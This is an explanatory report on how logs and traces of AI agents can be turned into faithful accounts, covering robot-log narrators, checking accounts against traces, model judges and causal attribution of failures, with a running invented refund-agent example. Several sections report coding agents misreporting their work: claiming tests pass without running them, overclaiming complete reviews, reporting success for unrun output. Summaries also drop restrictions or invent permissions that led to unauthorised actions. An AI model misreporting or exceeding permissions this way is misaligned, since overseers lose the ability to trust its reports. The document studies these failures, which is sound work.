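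GPT-4 marked at least 75% of the answers correct in every scenario. The model being tested had trouble with the robot's initial position. In the first scenario, it also had trouble with the order of the goals, and just over 50% of its answers about goals, locations and speeds were correct. In the third scenario, it sometimes failed to recognise that a goal had been cancelled. The researchers suspect that the retrieval step had selected the wrong chunk. A broad question about what had happened in the log also scored below 65% in that scenario. After they added a sentence asking for the sequence of events for each goal, correctness for general questions rose to around 75% or more.

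Only one of the sixteen questions, about the change of route, begins with "why", so the test doesn't show whether the architecture overcame the weakness with "why" questions that the group had found in 2023. A current model would probably be better than Llama 2 at keeping track of a cancelled goal, but it would still depend on what the curation and retrieval steps gave it.

Seventeen volunteers also rated 48 of the answers for understandability, satisfaction, detail, completeness and usefulness. They had a description of the robot's task and a map of each scenario. Most ratings were high, though the volunteers disagreed about several wrong or incomplete answers. These scales measure only how plausible an answer is.

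The paper treats a Cronbach's alpha of 0.979 as a sign of strong agreement in the human evaluation. Alpha measures whether ratings on the five scales rise and fall together. It would still be high if everyone rated a well-written but false explanation high on all five scales and a clumsy but accurate one low. The comparison between GPT-4 and the volunteers is also loose, because it relies on two charts looking similar.

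Storing a hash of a message to protect against tampering takes time. Over 108 runs, the researchers found that the more often the recorder stored a hash, the more messages it failed to save. The last column below applies their settings to messages about the status of the navigation goal, which arrived about once every 36 seconds.

| Messages hashed | Messages lost | Time between hashed goal-status messages |
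|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 5% | About 1 hour |
| 1 in 50 | Under 10% | About 30 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | Can exceed 30% on the busiest topics | About 6 minutes |
| All on slow topics, fewer on busy ones | Under 10% | 36 seconds |

The first setting, which Fernández-Becerra and colleagues call the most efficient, would protect at most one of about seventeen goal-status messages on a ten-minute drive. Someone could edit the others without breaking the chain. The last setting protects all of them and still loses less than 10% of messages, so it seems a much better choice for anyone who expects a dispute. Processor use stayed at around 30% in every setting, and memory use hardly changed.

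### Behaviour trees and ontologies

Some robots use a behaviour tree, which describes their task in a more orderly way than any log by dividing it into goals, subgoals and actions. The robot's software works through the branches and records which succeed and which fail. In the hospital, one branch might contain "go to the ward", "compute a path" and "follow the path", with "rotate and try again" as a fallback. If the log shows that "compute a path" failed just before the robot began to spin, the tree shows that the spinning was the fallback.

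*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work of this kind. Han and colleagues rearranged behaviour trees into goals, subgoals, steps and actions, and used the result to fill templates. LeMasurier and colleagues later gave the same structure to a language model. The structure leaves the model less to infer about an action's purpose, but it covers only what the designers put in the tree. The León model sometimes couldn't determine whether a failed step had since recovered, even with behaviour-tree entries in its log.

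Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues start from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions. They recorded 18 runs in which a person and a robot arm inspected trays of twelve metal cases. For each run, their software computed the number of inspections, the total time and a "cost", the number of times the robot was unsure and left a case for the person.

The software then identified the typical runs. For each property, it sorted the 18 values and found the shortest interval that contained at least 68% of them, which meant at least 13 values (0.68 × 18 = 12.24). A run counted as typical only if all three of its properties fell inside their intervals. The label depends heavily on the sample, and the researchers had deliberately varied the robot's confidence threshold and the person's sequence of actions.

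A program then compared the runs in pairs and wrote the results as correct but barely readable sentences. In the published example, one begins "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". A language model with 20 billion parameters rewrote this as "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y", followed by the figures. Plan X took 28.20 units of time, included 12 inspections and cost 0, while Plan Y took 40.35 units, included 18 inspections and cost 3.

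Across the 153 possible pairs, the rewriting cut the most detailed narratives from an average of 1,789 words to 132. Their score on a standard readability formula, where higher means easier, rose from 48 to 85. The rewriting failed badly on one pair, where the model cut the narrative from 4,876 words to 941 but made it much harder to read.

The researchers checked whether the rewriting had preserved the meaning by counting the words in each version, ignoring very common ones, and computing the cosine similarity of the counts. The average for the most detailed narratives was 0.79. This measure doesn't depend on word order. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so their similarity is exactly 1, although they contradict each other. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the rewritten comparisons are true. The researchers didn't test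 the narratives on human readers, and they acknowledge that they would learn more from a user study.

The division of labour is still attractive because ordinary software does the reasoning and the language model only has to reword the conclusions. But someone has to build the ontology, and the range of answers is narrow. A factory manager could learn that run Y had a cost of 3, and might reasonably take that for a sum of money. The manager couldn't learn from these three properties why the robot was unsure about a particular case.

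### Failed runs of a programming agent

In March 2026, Joshi applied a similar structure to software agents. The system first extracts error messages, the number of iterations and the execution pattern from a trace. GPT-4.1 receives these with a list of five failure categories and returns a category, a reason and a confidence score. GPT-4 then describes the root cause, how the failure unfolded and whether the agent's settings contributed. Other parts of the system draw a flow diagram and recommend fixes.

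Besides improving diagnosis, Joshi's system helped developers in the user study propose better repairs. Two expert reviewers rated the proposals an average of 4.3 out of 5 when developers used Joshi's system, 3.4 when they used the general-purpose explanation and 2.6 when they had only the trace. Eighteen of the twenty developers mentioned, without being asked, that the diagram had helped. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the diagram and the recommendations rather than the prose.

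The evidence for the automatic sorting is weaker. Joshi ran an agent 87 times on short programming problems, derived the categories from the 32 runs that failed, and tested the classifier on the same 32. It got 26 right, or 81%. But 18 of the failures belonged to one category, "exceeded iteration limit without progress", so a program that always chose it would have scored 56%. That category also describes how a run ended more than why it failed. Joshi had limited some runs to one or two iterations, and an agent stopped that early may have been doing nothing wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about planning failures, listing one among the 32 in its table but giving their share as 43.8% in the discussion.

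Fixed categories make accounts consistent, which the participants liked, but the categories suit only one type of agent. The shop would have to draw up its own list for refunds. Joshi also found that when several things went wrong at once, the system sometimes reported only the dominant one. For order 5512, a label such as "tool failure" would direct attention to the timeout and away from the unsupported sentence on line 4.

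### From screenshots to a narrative

An agent that works through a screen may leave very little text to retrieve, so a vision-language model has to produce some. One way is to go through the run action by action. For each action, the software gives the model the screenshot from just before it, the position of the pointer or the text typed, and the screenshot from just after. It asks what changed and puts the answers in order. For the version of the refund agent that met a warning box, part of an invented narrative might read:

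- Step 6: The agent clicked "Refund". A box appeared with the words "No damage report on file. Refund anyway?"
- Step 7: The agent clicked "Yes". The box closed, and the page showed a completed refund of 80 euros.

When the model compares neighbouring screenshots, a small box that was open for two seconds is the main difference between them. The model could easily miss the box if it received all the screenshots at once and had to summarise them. The comparisons produce ordinary text, which a reader model can search or shorten like any other log.

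The method takes a lot of computation, since a run of fifty actions requires fifty calls to the model and up to a hundred images. Longer runs are also more likely to contain an error. If the model misreads 1% of steps and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in fifty steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

The wording of the request also affects what the model writes. If the software prompts the model to describe what the agent was trying to do, the model may write that the agent clicked "Yes" after making sure the parcel was damaged. The two screenshots show only a warning, a click and a completed refund, and a careful narrative would include only those.

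## Whether the account matches the record

A model's account is faithful if it contains only claims the record supports and omits nothing essential. Premise 2 covers only the first condition, and an account can meet either condition without meeting the other.

### Unsupported claims and missing ones

A checker looks for unsupported claims by splitting the account into statements and searching the trace for lines that support each one. The table shows this check for the short account of order 5512, in which the agent "checked the order and the customer's mail, confirmed that the parcel had arrived damaged, and refunded 80 euros".

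| Claim | What the log contains | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checked the order | Line 2: the lookup returned a result | Yes |
| It checked the customer's mail | Line 3: the search timed out | No |
| It confirmed the damage | Lines 4 and 6: only the agent's own statements | No |
| It refunded 80 euros | Line 5: a refund call with no reply | Partly |

The claim about the mail conflicts with line 3, while the claim about the damage only lacks support. The claim about the refund is borderline, and a strict checker would accept only "called the refund tool for 80 euros".

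A manager is probably least likely to question the claim "confirmed the damage", because people expect a shop to check before it pays. The agent also used the word "confirmed" on line 6, and a reader model that copies it reports the agent's claim as something that happened.

An account can also mislead when the log supports every claim in it, as in "The agent looked up order 5512, called the refund tool for 80 euros and told the customer that it had confirmed the damage." Most readers would assume that the lookup had revealed the damage, because the account leaves out that the order record contained no damage report and that the mail search failed.

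An omission can reasonably be called essential if adding the missing entry would change the reader's answer to their question. The timeout matters to a manager who asks why the agent paid, but not to an accountant who asks how much it paid. Applying this test takes judgement, so omissions are harder to measure than inventions. The two conditions also conflict, and an account that fully meets one can still be useless as an explanation, as with a blank page, which contains nothing unsupported, or a copy of the log, which omits nothing.

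### A pipeline that checks its own pointers

The most detailed test of premise 2 comes from a group at Sapienza University of Rome. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that puts a structured report between the trace and the prose. It works in six steps:

1. Software converts the trace into a standard series of steps and marks each piece of text as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. Line 4 of the refund log would be a reflection.
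2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. For order 5512, these might be "the order arrived damaged" and "the customer receives a refund".
3. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled, judging by the agent's next action, and what evidence the agent had for them. It must attach a pointer to the relevant part of the trace each time.
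4. Fixed rules check the pointers and discard any that refer to text that doesn't exist or is of the wrong kind. An optional further check asks whether the text implies the requirement.
5. Ordinary software combines the results and labels each requirement at each step.
6. A language model writes the narrative from the labelled report and may refer only to what the report contains.

The pointers resemble the line numbers that the shop could ask for in a prompt, except that software checks them. The fixed rules alone can't establish whether a real line supports the claim attached to it, so that depends on the optional check.

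The labels come from three yes-or-no questions. Did the agent act as if the requirement were settled? Was there internal evidence, meaning text the agent produced itself, such as reflections and tool inputs? Was there external evidence, meaning something a tool or the environment returned? The answers can combine in eight ways.

| Agent treats it as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Group |
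|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Concordant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | Concordant |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Concordant |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Concordant |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Mismatch |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Mismatch |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Mismatch |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Mismatch |

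"Concordant" means that the agent's behaviour matches the available evidence. Vineis and colleagues describe the four mismatches as the core diagnostic output.

### The refund log under the eight labels

The agent's next action after the timeout was to call the refund tool, so it treated the requirement "the order arrived damaged" as met. Neither tool result shows damage, so there is no external evidence for the requirement. But line 4, "The order arrived damaged", is a reflection, which counts as internal evidence. It would also pass the optional check, since it plainly implies the requirement. The label is therefore "self grounded", and the refund counts as concordant.

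If we delete line 4 and change nothing else, no internal evidence remains, so the label becomes "ungrounded" and the refund counts as a mismatch. The agent had the same information about the parcel in both cases. Under this scheme, an agent that writes down an unfounded belief before acting on it gets a better result than one that acts without writing anything down.

Counting internal evidence makes sense for question answering, the task on which the researchers tested their system. An agent may correctly recall a capital city or work out a sum in its written reasoning, and it would be odd to call the answer ungrounded because no tool had returned it. But recall and reasoning cannot establish what happened to a particular parcel last week. A shop could fix this by marking the requirements that only an outside source can verify and treating "self grounded" as a mismatch for those.

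The label "self grounded" is still informative if someone reads it. The narrator could use it to write that only the agent's own statement supported the claim of damage, which would be entirely faithful. But an auditor with thousands of refunds to review may look only at the mismatches and miss order 5512, which will not be among them.

The scheme also has no category for contrary evidence, because evidence for a requirement is either "satisfied" or "open". Suppose line 2 had included a courier's photograph of an intact box. The external evidence for "the order arrived damaged" would still be open, as it is after a timeout, and the label would still be "self grounded". The label can also depend on how the model words the requirement. If the model had written "find out whether the order arrived damaged", the photograph could count as external evidence that the question was settled. The refund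 might then be labelled "fully grounded" even though the photograph was evidence against it.

### What the Rome group found

Vineis and colleagues ran the system on 548 traces. Two agents they built each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The other 116 traces came from another team's agent answering the same GAIA questions.

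They compared three ways of explaining each trace, all with gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model. The first was the full pipeline. The second had the model fill in the whole structured report from a single prompt and then used the same restricted narrator. The third and simplest gave the model the trace with a request to explain it.

For 32 of the traces, drawn from 12 questions, a human annotator built a reference report directly from the trace. The researchers then calculated:

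score = reference requirements that the generated report got right, over all steps / all reference requirements, over all steps

The pipeline's reports scored 0.816 on average and the single-prompt reports 0.061. Nearly three quarters of the single-prompt reports scored zero.

The gap is enormous, but the metric is strict. It counts a requirement as wrong if any part of its entry is wrong, including the label, the change since the last step or the choice of supporting evidence, so a score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false. If each entry had five parts and errors were independent, a model that got 57% of the parts right would score about 0.06 (0.57^5), and one that got 96% right would score about 0.82 (0.96^5). Real errors are not independent, but a strict metric can still make a large difference look much larger. The metric also measures accuracy within the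 researchers' own scheme, where the pipeline has an advantage because it calculates the labels with ordinary software.

The ratings of the finished narratives are easier to interpret. The table shows the percentage that people rated positively and, in the last column, the percentage that a model judge rated positively. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, in this case a version of Meta's Muse Spark.

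| Method | At least partly faithful to the trace | Complete | Well written | Good overall | Good overall (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline (32 narratives) | 100% | 94% | 94% | 97% | 91% |
| Single-prompt report, same narrator (31) | 87% | 48% | 87% | 55% | 68% |
| Direct prompt (23) | 48% | 70% | 57% | 22% | 83% |

The table covers only narratives that both people and the judge rated. People rated 26 directly prompted narratives in all and found 46% of them outright unfaithful, even though most readers found them reasonably complete. This is strong evidence against premise 2 for a small model with a simple prompt.

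The most surprising result is in the middle row, where 87% of the narratives were at least partly faithful even though the single-prompt reports they were based on were very poor by the strict metric. A narrator that could mention only what was in the report had less opportunity to invent things, but it also had less material, and only 48% of its narratives were complete, against 70% with the direct prompt. The comparison is rough because the rows don't cover quite the same traces, but it suggests that restricting the narrator reduces unsupported claims and, unless the report is good, increases omissions.

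### Why a model judge missed the difference

People rated the full pipeline 75 percentage points higher than the direct prompt in overall quality, while the judge rated it only eight points higher. The judge rated as poor just three of the 18 directly prompted narratives that people had rated as poor. A company relying on this judge to choose a method would have concluded that the direct prompt was nearly as good and much simpler.

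The judge did better when given the narrower task of comparing each narrative with the pipeline's structured report. It caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful to the trace, but it was somewhat too harsh, giving 60% positive ratings where people gave 81%.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) shows how a judge with nothing to check against can appear to work. The test used a simulated customer-support desk, where software inserted single faults into correct runs. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault. But it received exactly the same text for the clean version of each run, so it flagged those at the same rate. The useful measure is the difference:

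paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged

It was zero for these four faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every such fault and none of 100 clean runs. The refund agent could have written the same line 6 if it had found a photograph of a crushed box, so a judge that saw only the request and line 6 could not tell whether the agent had found one.

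Models can be too lenient even with access to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, asked a small model whether logged actions supported claims that programming agents had made in real sessions. On a sample of 99 harder claims, which simple text matching had failed to settle, the model accepted 67% and a person accepted 36%. Faults inserted by software into a simulated help desk are probably much easier to spot than unsupported claims like these.

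### How far the Rome results carry

The human ratings are based on only 12 questions. Each trace had one annotator, so the study can't show how closely two people would have agreed. Still, the differences were consistent. Across the four narrative ratings, the full pipeline beat the direct prompt in 80 of 104 comparisons and lost once.

The comparison also gave the pipeline more computation, since the pipeline calls the model at every step and the direct prompt uses a single call. Some of the benefit may come from this extra computation rather than from the scheme of requirements and evidence. A further test would be to let the model draft an account, check it line by line and revise it.

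Direct prompting produced no narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, even after up to 20 attempts. Some of these failures happened because the trace and prompt together exceeded the 250,000-token limit of the researchers' free Gemini plan. A different plan might have avoided those failures, so they are weak evidence against the method. The missing narratives didn't lower the method's quality ratings, because the researchers rated only the narratives that existed.

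The pipeline's reports were less accurate for the other team's agent, scoring 0.644, compared with 0.904 and 0.842 for the two agents the researchers had built. That agent's traces consisted mostly of its reasoning and contained no explicit calls to external tools. Every task was a question to answer, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for an agent that changes something outside the conversation, such as one that issues refunds.

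### Whether stronger models need the structure

Vineis and colleagues used only one reader model, so their study can't show whether a stronger one would succeed with a direct prompt. The closest evidence comes from a slightly different task, in which a model checks someone else's account against a trace.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that programming agents had written about their own work for real developers. Two of the researchers, one annotating and the other verifying, found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. The team then gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the reports and the preceding traces, and asked it, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It found 60% of the unfaithful claims, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When instructed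 to identify each claim, compare it with the record and look for known types of error, the same model found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of those it flagged were unfaithful.

Even a very strong model missed two in five unfaithful claims when it received only a general request, and structure still helped a great deal. The improvement looks smaller than in the Rome study, but the two scores measure different things, so we can't use them to calculate how much smaller it is. Yang and colleagues also wrote both the detector's instructions and the rules for the human annotation, which may have inflated the detector's score. In one disagreement, an agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file. The annotators accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, while the detector flagged it because nobody had checked that the file was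 there.

A check of pointers would miss some of the errors in their collection. One agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" in production. The trace contained a healthy result, but it belonged to an older version of the program, and the new one hadn't started. A pointer to that result would lead to a real line containing the right word, so checking the claim requires working out which version the line refers to.

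### Agents' own reports as a shortcut

A reader model given a very long trace may rely on the agent's final report, which is short, clear and already in prose. For order 5512, it would start from "Damage confirmed".

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much such reports contain. In 5,115 real programming sessions, the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9% of the actions. A model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, counting only types of action such as reading, writing and running a command.

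Most of those omissions are harmless, since few developers want to hear about every file an agent opened, but some leave out essential facts. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents doing reviews left at least one required file completely unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

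When an agent's account is wrong, it usually overstates the agent's success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which programming agents build or improve other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both test cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a checker with little time should start with the claims of success.

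An agent's stated plan is a poor check on its report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions (rank correlation 0.55). A reader model that consulted both would find that they agree and might never check the tool calls.

### Summaries of summaries

A long trace can also be summarised in stages. Agents already do this to their own histories, in a process called compaction. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, the harness replaces it with a summary and continues from there. This matters for explanation because the agent may have had only the summary of earlier events to work from, and because a reader model that condenses a log piece by piece can make the same summarising errors.

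In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The agents could not copy the reference program, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. Although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth was missing about two. The loss builds up because each summary is based on the one before, and nothing restores a dropped rule.

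On average, GPT-5.3-Codex summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 summaries left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 summaries left out 0.51. Better models may therefore leave out fewer rules, but the reasoning settings could also explain some of the difference, because Claude ran at maximum and the other two at medium.

Of 269 user instructions in real sessions, the next summary dropped 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The customer's request contains such a restriction, "if it arrived damaged". An account that omitted it would read "The customer asked for a refund of order 5512, and the agent issued it", and readers would have no reason to ask about damage.

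Summaries can also add content that isn't in the record. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, ran small open models on simulated office and programming tasks with a separate list of what each agent had permission to do. In fresh runs, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries from two models contained a restriction that didn't exist, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained a permission that didn't exist. In one case, a man approved a change and then withdrew his approval, but the summary recorded the approval as conditional.

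These rates are probably too low, because Chu used two AI readers and gave them only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. A person who reread 60 of the cases found unsupported statements in 12 that the AI readers had not both confirmed. Even a rate of 1.3% would produce about 130 false permissions in 10,000 summaries, and an inquiry into a refund would depend on who approved it. The false permissions also affected later behaviour. In two sets of reruns, replacing them with neutral text cut the number of runs with an unauthorised action from 24 to 7 out of 120, although Chu pooled those sets only after seeing the results.

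Giving the reader model the whole trace avoids repeated summarising, but long inputs cause errors of their own. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that most of the models tested invented more as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 was good at finding facts in the documents but made up answers to about 30% of the questions about things that weren't there. One model improved with length, and newer models may do better. This weakness is serious for explanations because people often ask about events that never happened. For example, a manager might ask what the customer's photograph showed when the log contains no photograph. The shop already knows the right answer to such questions, so it can use them to test its reader model before relying on it.

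## Which event caused the outcome

Premise 3 is that the account identifies what caused the outcome. A log lists events in order, and readers can easily mistake that order for an explanation. "The mail search timed out, and the agent then refunded 80 euros" is faithful to the record, but the agent might have issued the refund anyway. Saying that the timeout caused the refund implies that the refund would not have happened without the timeout, which the log can't show because it only records what did happen.

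*Can Claude Fix Itself?* describes a language model that keeps mistaking correlation for causation. Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, uses Claude to investigate outages. The servers cache the work they have already done on each prompt. Losing the cache causes errors and forces the servers to process many prompts again, so requests roughly double as the errors begin. Given the graph of request volume, Claude answers every time that volume went up and the company needs more servers, but more servers would not restore the cache. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. Claude is much better at gathering evidence. It once traced an odd error message, which Palcuie would have filed as an ordinary bug, to thousands of apparently fraudulent accounts.

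### The decisive step

Failure attribution means identifying the step or component that caused a run to fail. Researchers usually look for the decisive step, the earliest step at which replacing the agent's wrong action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If τ(t) is the run that would have followed from correcting the action at step t of a failed run, the decisive step is

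t* = min { t : τ(t) succeeds }

Suppose the shop counts the refund for order 5512 as a failure because the agent paid without evidence of damage. At least three things could be called the cause.

| Candidate | What would have to be different | Would the agent still have paid? |
|---|---|---|
| The timeout (line 3) | The search works and finds no mention of damage | Perhaps not, with two results that show no damage |
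| The unsupported sentence (line 4) | The agent writes that it could not confirm the damage | Probably not, if the sentence affected its next action |
| The missing permission check (no line) | The payment function waits for an employee's approval | No, if the employee looked at the order first |

The definition best fits line 4, the agent's earliest recorded mistake. The agent was right to search the mail, so line 3 contains no wrong action to correct. The log has no line for the agent's failure to repeat the search, which someone could call the real mistake, or for the missing permission check, so a method that must answer with a line number can't choose either. The engineer who maintains the mail search, the agent's developer and the shop's manager could each reasonably name a different cause, because each can change a different thing.

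The test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose the timeout and a rule in the system prompt to trust small claims would each have been enough to make the agent pay. If the shop removes only one of them, the agent still pays because of the other. Neither passes the test alone, although together they explain the payment.

Some papers define the cause differently. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the first critical failure from which the run could not recover. In the refund case that would probably be line 5, since the agent could still have corrected itself after line 4. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to the failure. Its annotators also set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose later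 effects best explain the bad result, even if smaller mistakes came before it. Two methods could therefore pick different lines of the same log and both be right by their own definitions.

### How often models find it

Who&When, a dataset from 2025, became the model for later tests of failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from hand-built ones. Several people independently read each log, marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, and settled their differences by discussion. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Identifying the agent is easier because a run has far fewer agents than steps, but a developer who knows only the agent may still have to read a hundred messages.

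*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task. A model has to find and classify the errors in 148 long traces, which people had annotated using a fixed list of error types. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Later models still did badly when they worked from the trace alone. The best one Bi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1, reached 18% accuracy.

Such scores depend on human labels, which can be doubtful. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that the Who&When annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases and at first disagreed on about 20%. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the label doubtful in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistake. In five, a supervising agent had given a bad instruction and another agent had carried it out badly, so it made little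 sense to blame only one of them. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones, so much of its apparent failure may come from the labels.

*Who&When Pro*, the successor to Who&When, avoids human judgement by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run up to a chosen step, inserts one error and lets the agents continue. It keeps only the runs that then fail. The dataset has 12,326 of these, each with a known agent, step and type of error. *AgenTracer* (2025) had earlier built more than 2,000 labelled examples by inserting faults into successful runs and correcting steps in failed ones.

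Labels of this kind are a large improvement, because someone changed the step and the outcome changed with it. But if the agent sometimes fails from that point anyway, a harmless inserted error could appear to have caused the failure. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines 311 runs from ALFAgent, one of the agent systems in the dataset. In these logs, the agent's written reasoning stops where the researchers inserted the error, so a model could find the step by looking for the gap.

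Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope, a system that converts a trace into a graph before a model looks for errors. The table compares its accuracy with the original results on Who&When.

| Test | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams, AgentScope | Not given | 25% to 78% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams, AgentScope | Not given | 22% to 34% |

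On the hand-built teams, AgentScope found the marked step in at most 20 of 58 runs. Bi and colleagues also built a dataset, AgentErrata, by inserting errors into successful runs. Accuracy on that dataset ranged from 28% to 54%. They argue that Who&When often marks the first possible mistake, which a capable agent may later repair. If they are right, some of AgentScope's wrong answers are reasonable, but nobody can tell how many from the score.

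*Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduces a benchmark whose traces include what each agent received as well as what it wrote. It reports that using the full traces improved attribution accuracy by up to 76.5%.

People agree much more on coarser questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a programming benchmark into categories that separate an agent's errors from defects in the task. Their agreement was 0.929 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A model that could run code and tests while it investigated reached about 0.83. A shop might be able to find out reliably whether the agent or the mail system caused a failure long before it can find out which line of the log was responsible.

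### Attributions as untested hypotheses

Ma and colleagues call an attribution read from a log an "untested hypothesis". It claims that the outcome would have been different if the chosen step had changed, but the log records only the original run. Even if every annotator chose the same step, the claim would still be untested. This objection applies to human experts as much as to language models.

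A large collection of logs doesn't solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from a set of tests in which attackers hid instructions in the material that agents read. The instructions were in replies from online services in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the test tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the data showed no clear difference between service replies and local files. They also cite a well-known study of agent failures which found that faulty checking was common in successful runs too.

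DoVer, the system that Ma and colleagues built, tests attributions by acting on them. It works in four stages:

1. A language model divides the log into trials, each beginning where the agents made a new plan.
2. For each trial, the model proposes a faulty step or agent and gives a reason.
3. It turns the proposal into a specific edit, either a revised plan or a clearer instruction from the supervising agent to another agent.
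4. The software restores the run to that point, makes the edit, lets the agents continue and measures whether they do better.

If the run succeeds after the edit, the result supports the hypothesis. If the agents carry out the edit properly and still fail, the result counts against it. With a team of agents called Magentic-One, DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. With a different framework, on arithmetic problems, it turned 49% of failures into successes. On the Magentic-One tasks, it confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided. Some edits could not have worked, because DoVer changes only messages and plans. For example, a better instruction can't give a web-browsing agent the ability to search within a page.

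A successful repair is weaker evidence about the original cause than it seems. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each rescue the same run. An instruction such as "Ask the courier for a photograph before you pay" might prevent the refund for order 5512 regardless of why the agent wrote line 4, so its success would not show that the lack of that instruction caused the refund.

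The run might also have succeeded without the edit. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, therefore credit a repair only with the success it adds:

net gain = P(success after the new action) − P(success after the original action)

Both probabilities come from rerunning the same agent from the same point many times. Liao and Liang note that some methods accept a repair if at least two of three reruns succeed. If reruns with the original action succeed 30% of the time, a repair that changes nothing would pass this test with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%.

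### Twenty reruns with the timeout and twenty without

An executed counterfactual is a rerun of the agent with one recorded event changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the shop restores a test copy of its systems, in which no real money can move, to the moment before the mail search returned. It then runs the agent 20 times with the timeout and 20 times with a working search that finds no mention of damage. The results below are invented.

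| Result of the mail search | Reruns | Refunds without evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Works, no mention of damage | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The difference is 60 percentage points. This estimate is rough because each group has only 20 runs, and the 95% interval is about 30 to 77 points. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large. The shop can conclude that the timeout makes an unsupported refund much more likely for this agent in this situation.

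The reruns don't show with certainty that the timeout caused the refund for order 5512. The agent issued a refund in 2 of the 20 runs in which the search worked, so it might have done so in the original run even without the timeout. If a timeout never prevents a refund that the agent would otherwise have made, then (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 86%, of the refunds made after a timeout depended on the timeout. That is strong evidence for a claim about a single event, but it rests on an assumption that the reruns don't test.

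The timeout was not sufficient either, because the agent didn't make an unsupported refund in six of the 20 timeout runs. Something else varied among the 20 runs, and the sentence on line 4 is an obvious candidate. The shop could check this by keeping the timeout, replacing line 4 with "I could not confirm the damage", and running the agent 20 more times. If the unsupported refunds almost disappeared, both the timeout and the sentence would pass the test, so neither could be called the only cause.

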